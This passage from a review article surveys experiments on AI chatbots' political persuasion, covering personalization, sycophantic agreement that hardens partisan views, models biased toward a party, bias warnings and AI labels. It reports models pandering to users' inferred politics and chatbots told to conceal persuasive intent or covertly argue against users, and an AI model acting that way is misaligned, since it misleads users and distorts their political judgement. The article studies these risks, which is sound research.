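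That is still a large effect, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher. The 2025 article called it statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026), correcting the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. Only 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, so the experiment was too small to show whether the facts helped.

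The experiment is also a poor test of commitment, because the researchers randomly assigned people a side to argue. Someone who dislikes school uniforms might have to defend them, and dislike them even more after hearing GPT-4's case against them. This would count as persuasion in the analysis, though GPT-4 only strengthened an opinion the person already held. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have reinforced people's commitments rather than overcome them.

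Salvi and colleagues sorted the topics by how strong people's opinions on them were. On the topics with the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with personal facts no longer did significantly better than a human. But its estimated odds of persuading people were still 64.2 percent higher, with a confidence interval from 14.7 percent lower to 216.1 percent higher. This is hardly evidence that strong opinions gave protection. The ratings of opinion strength also came from a separate group of 60 people, not from the participants.

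GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without facts about the listener. Salvi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the facts changed which points it raised. That would fit the idea of choosing the issue to suit the listener.

### Facts mattered more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of personalization as part of their British experiments, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. They tried three methods. The simplest gave the chatbot a person's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. Another trained the model on persuasive conversations, about half of which included data about the participant. The most elaborate used a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would best persuade that person.

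Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and it added no more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is real but small compared with the average of 9.4 points for a conversation. The two more elaborate methods also used much richer data than Hackenburg and Margetts had. The data included party and ideology, as well as how confident people were in their opinion and how important the issue was to them. Personalization therefore added very little even when the model had information about attitude strength.

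The comparison chatbots could read people's replies, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation, not the full effect of tailoring. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than static messages from the same models. Some of that advantage may come from answering people's objections, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more arguments. Lin and colleagues' Polish test without personalization was too imprecise to show how much of the advantage comes from answering objections.

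Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbots' instructions. Telling a chatbot to use moral reframing made it significantly less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful instruction was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. This result doesn't rule out moral reframing, because the chatbot had to guess people's moral values, which the researchers never measured. Time spent on values may also have left less room for evidence.

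Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may change a conversation in other ways. Still, the pattern held across instructions and model training methods, and the number of claims accounted for about 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion.

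When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But falsehoods didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models may become less accurate because they run out of good evidence and keep making claims.

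The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 points for all participants, though opponents also had more room to move. A chatbot with a large supply of plausible facts therefore seems to pose a greater risk to an opposed voter than one with personal information about them.

### Memory and longer acquaintance

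Over months, an AI assistant could learn much more about a person than a file with ten entries contains. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested richer data with 992 people who asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had a summary of a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies and life events, another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information.

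People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI or accept more of its bad suggestions in a test at the end. After the first session, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take the AI's advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The instructions to personalize may have made the AI's advice less welcome, much as similar instructions may have weakened GPT-4's messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

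Memory might matter more over time. People's disclosure of personal details rose faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations, and they may also have accepted more of its plausible suggestions. Both findings are exploratory, and a conversation about setting boundaries with a friend is very different from one about changing parties. But if people tell an assistant more because it remembers them, it will have more information to use if someone instructs it to persuade them.

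*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is more directly about politics. Its 3,160 participants used an AI assistant for four weeks before any persuasion began, and those who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot.

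The effect of the hidden persuasion didn't vary with how extreme people's initial attitudes were. The open conversation may have moved people with more extreme attitudes less, but that result depends on the analysis. Neither pattern suggests that strong views made people easier to move. However, the experiment had no comparison group with an unpersonalized assistant, 40 percent of the treated group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and few Americans have firm views on the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a familiar assistant could do if it argued openly about something its user cared about.

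In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. GPT-4 used people's profiles to personalize its texts, but these were no more persuasive than neutral ones. A much smaller model was more persuasive after training on persuasive arguments than before. All the models personalized their texts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of personalization, but it does show that giving a model someone's profile doesn't guarantee it will persuade them.

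### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers making different comparisons. The large effect in the debate experiment is the difference between a personalized AI and a human. When researchers compare a personalized AI with the same AI without personal data, the estimated effects range from a small loss in persuasion to a possible gain, and the most precise estimate is less than half a point.

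Researchers have also measured different outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Matz and others (2024), who found that people judged messages matched to their psychological profiles more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior, and providing more information didn't explain the AI's success in getting people to act. Personal data could therefore help get people to sign or donate even if it does little to change their opinions.

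The type of data may matter too. Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts when personality would have been a better guide. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get such data. Their answer makes the null result relevant to ordinary campaigns. It is less reassuring about AI companies, whose products may learn far more about their users than a campaign can find in a voter database. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political ads matched to personality, but the eight-week study describes the effects of such targeting as modest.

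Knowing a person's traits is also different from knowing which message works on people with those traits. GPT-4 tailored its messages without data on which ones worked, whereas Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) first tested a set of messages and used machine learning to find which ones suited which people. Hackenburg and Margetts report that this kind of targeting beat other strategies, though only on some issues. It clearly shifted views on an immigration policy when other messages did not, while on basic income, randomly chosen messages worked just as well. This is the pattern to expect if the best message varies from person to person on some issues but not on others.

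### What researchers have not tested

None of these trials both randomly assigned tailored messages and compared the benefit of tailoring between strong and weak partisans. The closest results concern the direction of people's views, their political engagement or the average strength of opinion on a topic. The trials found no large average benefit, so tailoring a message to someone's party is unlikely to make it much more persuasive to most committed partisans, but a benefit among a small group of them might not show up in the average.

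Researchers also haven't tested the most promising way to use a commitment, which is to find an issue on which a loyal voter disagrees with their party. In nearly all of these experiments the researchers chose the issue, so the AI could not look for one. A proper test would have an AI learn a partisan's views on many issues, then argue for the rival candidate on either the issue on which the partisan most disagrees with their party or one picked at random. To test moral reframing, researchers would need to measure people's values, then give the AI either those values or someone else's, while keeping the amount of evidence the same.

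## Does an AI that agrees with partisans push them further?

An AI that agrees with a loyal voter meets none of the objections that an AI arguing for the rival candidate has to overcome. Most of the experiments so far would miss any harm the agreeing AI did, because they measure movement toward the other side.

Suppose a voter rates her candidate 100 out of 100 and is 60 percent sure of a false claim that the rival took a bribe. A chatbot agrees with her and adds an invented detail, which leaves her 95 percent sure. An experiment on candidate preference would record no effect, since her rating is still 100, but she may donate or vote because of her stronger belief.

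### How agreement could harden a view

People can get one-sided information by choosing sources that share their politics and by checking welcome claims less closely than unwelcome ones, as Taber and Lodge's students did. Chatbots add a third cause, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to training, in which people rank a model's answers and tend to prefer the agreeable ones.

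A partisan's views can harden without his changing sides. A Republican who reads only Republican sources collects more reasons for his opinions. If he reads both parties' sources but checks only the Democratic ones, he keeps the bad Republican arguments along with the good ones. If he asks a sycophantic chatbot for a fair summary, he may get a one-sided answer without knowing it.

Even a careful reasoner can go wrong this way. Imagine two voters who ask an AI whether a crime bill worked. One is 60 percent sure that it did and the other is 60 percent sure that it failed. Many studies exist, with mixed results, and each study is twice as likely to reach the right verdict as the wrong one. The AI gives each voter three studies that support what the voter already thinks. If they both treat these as a fair sample, each calculates:

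(60 ÷ 40) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or about 92 percent

Both are now much surer of their opposing views because they assumed the AI had not picked the studies to suit them. But it would have found three studies that agreed with each of them whatever the truth was, so its answer was not evidence, and both should have stayed at 60 percent.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a general mathematical version of this argument and tests it on a number puzzle, in which people try to work out a hidden rule from examples. Among 105 people who got their examples from an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Others got random examples that fit the true rule, some of which contradicted their guesses. The puzzle isn't political, so the result shows that agreeable evidence can raise confidence even when no loyalty is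 involved.

### Do chatbots agree with partisans?

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and found that the answers shifted to suit the apparent politics of the person asking. The models accommodated conservatives more than liberals when users stated their identity.

Users may not need to state their political views for a model to mirror them. In a study reported by Penn State, a model mirrored people's views more when it could accurately infer them from earlier conversations. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) looks for the mechanism and identifies a pattern of activity inside a model that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic ones. It also shows that researchers can manipulate this pattern. The model seems to infer the user's party and tailor its reply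 to match.

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test, used a separate language model to play voters with five political identities, from far left to far right. The simulated voters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, but didn't state their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the voter's opening view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different sources to different voters. For example, Grok recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the far-left voter.

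Bisbee and colleagues had told the simulated voters to win the chatbots over, whereas many real users just ask a question. The rate of agreement therefore partly reflects how easily the chatbots gave in to argument. The chatbots expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts depending on the voter's politics, but ChatGPT tended to give everyone the consensus view when a question had a plain yes-or-no answer or when hedging would have looked bad.

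### What an agreeable chatbot does to opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effect in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and asked 1,019 people about abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

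The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the reverse. The control group makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation. The disagreeable chatbots' effect fits Velez and Liu's finding that calm disagreement doesn't backfire.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, some agreeable chatbots offered facts supporting the person's side, while others only validated the person. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its chatbot without removing most of the political effect.

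Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The same mistake made both voters in the crime bill example too confident. People who think an agreeable chatbot is neutral will treat the facts it selects as a fair sample.

These experiments show that agreement can harden opinions in one short conversation. They don't show how long the effect lasts, and the chatbots were instructed to agree, which makes them more one-sided than most commercial products.

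### Chatbots that take a party's side

A chatbot can also favor one party regardless of who is using it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. Participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics, two that liberals tend to favor (such as multifamily housing) and two that conservatives tend to favor (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage).

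The table shows how much the slanted chatbots changed the odds of a larger shift toward their side, compared with the neutral chatbot. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means no difference. The figures are converted from Fisher and colleagues' regression coefficients, and starred figures could be due to chance.

| Participants and topic | Own side's chatbot | Other side's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
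| Democrats, conservative topic | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 1.0* | 4.2 |
| Republicans, conservative topic | 1.2* | 2.2 |
| Republicans, liberal topic | 4.1 | 0.8* |

A chatbot on people's own side had a clear effect in two of the four rows. Fisher and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect among Republicans on conservative topics, because they already agreed strongly. The clear effect among Republicans on liberal topics is doubtful evidence of hardening. The neutral chatbot moved both parties in a liberal direction on those topics, so the large difference between it and the conservative chatbot may reflect Republicans with the conservative chatbot staying closer to where they started.

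In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot on a person's own side made a significant difference to all eight results (four budget items for each party), while the chatbot on the other side made a significant difference to only four.

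Fisher and colleagues conclude that people moved even more when the chatbot shared their politics, but their figures don't establish this. A larger number of significant results doesn't mean a larger effect. People who used the other side's chatbot made the biggest average changes to the budgets. Democrats with the conservative chatbot, for example, cut education by 5.7 points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. The other side's chatbot also has the larger estimate in three of the four rows in the table.

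The experiment shows that a chatbot can pull partisans further toward their own party's priorities when they make a decision, not only when they rate an opinion. Its method resembles the use of one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' work. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different topics, such as public safety and veterans in the conservative version.

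### Do people choose an AI that agrees with them?

In experiments, researchers decide which chatbot each person gets. In everyday life, an agreeable AI can harden people's views only if they use it. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred and chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones.

Choices between real products show a similar but weaker pattern. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, made by Anthropic. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 in a later task, even though that task paid people for accurate answers. Overall, 71 percent returned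 to a model they had preferred before, perhaps out of habit or because they thought the model was good, as well as for political reasons.

People are more drawn to a chatbot that shares their politics when its politics are obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots, one that drew on outlets such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC and one that drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8 percent of liberals, but only 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

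Other evidence suggests people want neutrality. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans rated AI answers to contentious political questions. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than answers slanted toward either party, although partisans rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than other people did.

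These results may be compatible. Hall's participants rated answers to standard questions, while Rathje and colleagues' participants talked to a chatbot about their own opinions. People who want an unbiased chatbot may choose a sycophantic one if they take its agreement as a sign that it is unbiased.

Such choices could also change the models. Companies train them on feedback from users, so a model with mostly Republican users may learn to give answers that Republicans like. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback from users who were 90 percent Democratic for one model and 90 percent Republican for the other. After training, the two models in a pair chose different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a simulation that combined this learning with users' choices,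 small initial differences between models could grow, because each model attracted a more partisan audience and then learned from it.

A 90-to-10 split is far more extreme than the differences in the choice experiment, and Törnberg and colleagues meant it as a stress test. In the simulation, differences grew only if users cared enough about a model's politics and models responded strongly enough to feedback. When a small model learned from everyone's feedback together, most of the difference disappeared. The simulation illustrates one way AI systems could drift apart, but nobody has shown that commercial ones are doing so.

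### False claims that favor one's own side

A committed voter may be good at spotting the other party's lies and still believe many of their own party's. He and colleagues cite research by Frenda and others (2013) and Xiong and others (2023) suggesting that people are particularly susceptible to misinformation that supports their political positions.

This doesn't have to mean that people are worse at telling true from false when a claim suits them. Suppose a Republican believes the following shares of headlines:

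| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor Republicans | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Favor Democrats | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The Republican in this invented example tells true claims from false ones equally well, whichever party they favor. But he is more willing to believe anything that favors Republicans, so he accepts half the false claims that favor his own side and fewer than a third of those that favor the other. By the standard of protection set out at the start, his commitment has not improved his judgment, though it has changed which false claims he accepts. A chatbot that agrees with him will mostly offer the kind of false claim he is more likely to accept.

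Partisans can accept a correction even from the other side. In He and colleagues' first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines. Half the headlines were true and half false, and half leaned left and half right. Participants then checked four headlines with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one, both running on GPT-5.1, and rated their trust again. Across both experiments, the chatbots lowered trust in false headlines, and it made no difference whether people thought the chatbot shared their politics.

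When a true headline was far from a person's own politics, a chatbot that also seemed far from their politics raised their trust in the headline somewhat less than a moderate chatbot did. People were therefore a little less willing to accept an uncomfortable truth from the other side's chatbot than to give up a falsehood.

The chatbots also changed people's trust when they gave the wrong verdict. If people consult a chatbot on their own side and it wrongly confirms a story that suits them, they will probably believe the story more. The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also showed that an AI can make people believe false things, but all the participants started out unsure. No experiment described here had a chatbot tell firm partisans equally plausible lies for and against their party, so it is still unknown how much the two kinds of lie would differ in effect when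 an AI tells them.

### Chatbots that agreed without hardening anyone's position

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that agreement makes people more extreme. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position. GPT-4.1 then talked to them as a member of their own or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

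People who talked to an agreeing member of their own party did not end up with more extreme positions than the other groups. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own view, which they had been able to correct. But a ceiling can't fully explain the result, because people at the top of a scale can still move down. If disagreement had softened their views, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the groups should still have differed.

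Another difference is that Rathje and colleagues had their chatbots validate or question people's beliefs, while Kim, Seckin and colleagues had theirs express a view as a typical party member might. The party-member chatbots may have given people fewer new facts, and one-sided facts changed attitudes most in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. No one has tested this explanation directly.

The groups did differ in how much warmer they felt toward their own party than toward the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, this gap was 3.1 points smaller among those whose own-party chatbot disagreed and 5.3 points smaller among those whose opposing-party chatbot agreed. Every group had a political conversation, so the agreeing own-party chatbot might have increased partisan hostility, or it might have had no effect while the others reduced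 it. At least four weeks later, the differences had disappeared.

People were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, and most willing to have such a conversation again. So even if one agreeable conversation does little, people may have many of them. None of these experiments tracked how extreme and certain people's opinions were over weeks of using an agreeable political chatbot. The experiment on stealth persuasion lasted eight weeks, but it tested an assistant that argued against its users.

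Chatbots can also make partisans more open to each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people spent five minutes talking either to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party or to one that debated cats and dogs. They then had to choose between talking to a real person from the other party and reflecting on death. Those who had talked to the partisan chatbot were more likely to choose the conversation. But the researchers assigned the chatbots, and the choice experiments suggest that many partisans would not have chosen to talk to one from the other party.

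The election experiments by Lin and colleagues also give little sign of hardening among aligned voters, though a ceiling effect may have hidden it.

### Are strong partisans more exposed than weak ones?

No experiment has shown that an AI that agrees with partisans pushes them further, though it is reasonable to suspect so. Fisher and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, not strong partisans with weak ones. The main results from Rathje and colleagues are averages over all participants.

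The closest evidence comes from Bisbee and colleagues, who report that the chatbots adapted most to the extreme identities. Each simulated voter ended the conversation with a codeword if the chatbot seemed to have come around. Averaged over both sides and three tones of voice, this happened in about 86 percent of conversations for the two extreme identities, 78 percent for the two mainstream partisan ones and 64 percent for the centrist. But the two mainstream identities differed widely, with one winning agreement 94 percent of the time, more often than either extreme, and the other only 63 percent.

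More importantly, the voters were simulated, so the experiment shows how chatbots treat people who sound extreme but can't show how that treatment affects them. Sounding extreme is also different from being a strong partisan, as Bankert and Zingher's survey showed.

Strong partisans could face a greater risk even if each agreeable conversation affected everyone equally, because they might have more of them. Suppose one such conversation makes anyone 2 points more certain, and strong partisans choose an agreeable chatbot 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for weak partisans. The average increase would be 1.6 points for strong partisans and 1.0 for weak ones. The choice experiments compare the two parties, or liberals with conservatives, so they don't show whether strong partisans seek out agreement more than weak ones do.

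## Does distrust of the AI protect partisans?

People tend to see bias in an AI that argues against them, as they did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. This suspicion could protect a committed voter from the other side's chatbot, however good its arguments are.

Source credibility is how knowledgeable and honest the sender of a message seems to its audience. A buyer can reasonably ignore a car dealer who praises every car on the lot, since the dealer would praise a bad car too. Similarly, according to *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), partisans typically discount factual claims when the wording suggests that someone from the other side wrote them.

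### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against their party

Many people don't yet see chatbots as partisan, but politicians are starting to describe them that way. Donald Trump, for example, has often called AI "woke". In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether such accusations make a chatbot less persuasive.

In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked Americans about six economic claims that academic economists generally reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The final sample was 2,144 people who believed at least one of the claims. Each person discussed a claim they believed with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model (GPT-4.1) to persuade people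 of the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- no warning
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased and aren't the last word on contested issues
- a light partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party
- a strong partisan warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of Altman with a politician from the other party

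In the strong warning, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the false claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the light partisan warning and by 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning cut persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40) and the light one by 23 percent. The general warning made no detectable difference. The share of people who gave up the claim altogether was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent with the strong one.

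So even the strong warning left most of the persuasive effect in place. The exact share is uncertain because these figures are before-and-after changes, which include some regression to the mean. If that accounted for 0.3 points in each group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 0.90 points without the warning and 0.56 with it, a 38 percent reduction.

Strong partisans did not respond to the warning differently from weak partisans and leaners. The warning's effect also did not depend reliably on people's party, their hostility to the other party or their trust in AI. The experiment was large enough to compare whole groups but could easily have missed modest differences between subgroups. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested only whether partisan strength changed the warning's effect, not whether strong partisans were persuaded less in the first place.

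### Distrust also blocked accurate information

The warning made people resist corrections that economists endorse. That counts as protection only if they would have resisted false claims even more. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have.

The warnings also didn't depend on which way ChatGPT leaned. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only real facts and authentic photos, yet they convinced more Democrats that ChatGPT was biased against Democrats and more Republicans that it was biased against Republicans. A politician could do the same by choosing which facts to mention. Voters who learn to distrust a chatbot this way may resist it even when it is right.

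The distrust may also last beyond the conversation. People who saw the strong warning were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again and trusted AI in general slightly less. A warning meant to protect voters from manipulative chatbots could therefore also discourage them from using accurate ones.

People given the strong warning wrote and argued more, but were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But a careful person who has just learned that a source is biased would also question it more closely. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether warned people objected more to weak arguments than to strong ones.

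### Why a party leader's disagreement had less effect

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found that arguments were no less persuasive to partisans who learned that their own party's leader disagreed. They tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues in a survey experiment, and told some of the American partisans taking part that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, took the opposite position. This information, called a party-leader cue, might seem at least as good a reason to reject an argument as distrust of the AI that wrote it.

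The cues changed people's attitudes, often by more than the messages did, but Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that the cues made the messages less persuasive. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the results and found they held up under several further checks.

Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, explains that people treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. A warning about bias may work differently, by making the argument itself weaker evidence. These invented figures for support for a policy, from 0 to 100, show the difference:

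| | Without the argument | With the argument | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other information | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Own leader opposes the policy | 32 | 42 | 10 |
| Warning that the source is biased | 40 | 47 | 7 |

The leader's opposition lowers support by 8 points, but the argument still raises it by 10. The warning makes the argument less persuasive but has no effect on people who don't read the argument.

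This seems the most likely way to reconcile the two studies, though nobody has tested both kinds of information in one experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no group that read a warning but didn't discuss the economic claim. However, the warnings didn't mention rent control or taxes, so they probably wouldn't have changed views on those subjects by themselves.

Conversation may also have mattered. Warned people argued with ChatGPT, which they couldn't have done with a fixed message. A third possibility is hostility, which made unwelcome evidence less persuasive in Kim's experiments. The line about Hitler may well have angered Republicans, but anger at Altman can't be the main explanation, because the light warning didn't mention him and still produced most of the effect.

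A leader can still protect supporters from being won over without making them less open to arguments. In the table, a voter who hears both the leader and the argument ends up at 42, close to the original 40. An AI arguing for a policy would seem to have failed, although its argument had its full effect. The protection would end if the leader changed position or stopped talking about the issue.

### Labels that identify the AI

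Three experiments found that telling people they were dealing with an AI didn't make it less persuasive, which suggests that people don't distrust AI as such.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the label made no significant difference, whatever people's political party. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels, so disbelief can't easily explain why the labels made no significant difference.

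Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found the same result in conversations with a chatbot, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. It raised support for benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.21 points five weeks later. Posing as a human added 0.00 points at first and 0.02 later, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

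Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot, knowing that it represented a campaign for the policy. Some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, similar to the disclosure European Union law now requires. Others saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

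Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. People learned little from the label, since at least 98 percent in every group realized that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

People who had seen the instructions argued back more, felt colder toward the chatbot and disapproved more of the campaign's methods. The effect of this disclosure didn't depend reliably on whether they had supported the policy beforehand, so voters who opposed the policy didn't seem to need the disclosure any less than others. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured initial support for a policy, not attachment to a party.

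The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers only that the AI would try to persuade them, the effect of the conversation fell slightly at most. In the British experiment, the instruction to hide the goal may have mattered more than the intent to persuade, because it made the chatbot look dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, so a disclosure might reduce persuasion by fewer points on other issues.

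### Does trust in AI make people easier to persuade?

Lin and colleagues' Canadian results suggest that distrust of the AI protects partisans, but other evidence is weaker. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, neither trust in language models nor a belief that they are neutral reliably changed how far people's views moved. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the hidden persuasion moved the views of people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and those of people who didn't by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

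These comparisons can't establish that trust causes persuasion, because trusting people differ from others in many ways. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans, at random, that a chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, which should affect how much they trusted it. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against each person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

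Before the conversation, people thought the supposedly Chinese chatbot was less honest and well-meaning than the American one, but just as competent. Yet both shifted people's views by similar amounts, about 10 points out of 100 on average. People may have seen little reason for a Chinese company to mislead them about social media, but an obvious reason for a chatbot biased against their party to mislead them about taxes.

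Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst's experiment was also too small to rule out a difference of less than about 0.28 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning had an effect of about 0.22, so the Chinese label could have worked almost as well as that warning without the experiment detecting it.

### What if the AI hides its side?

If partisans discount a source because they know its side, a persuader can avoid this by hiding its side, which may be easy for a chatbot. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to one side's claims or examine one side's ideas more harshly. Each answer can look reasonable alone, so users may need to compare many answers to notice the pattern.

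In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, people didn't know whether a chatbot favored a side, or which one. Chatbots instructed to argue for one side moved people 10.6 percentage points further than chatbots that discussed the issue without such instructions, which had no detectable effect.

However, partisans may still have resisted when the chatbot's side was hidden. People moved about 6 points less when the chatbot argued against their own party, perhaps because they recognized the other side's arguments even without a label. This would be direct evidence that commitment protects people, but it needs replication. The researchers had predicted no difference, their pilot study had pointed the other way, and the result was significant only when they combined the steered and unsteered chatbots.

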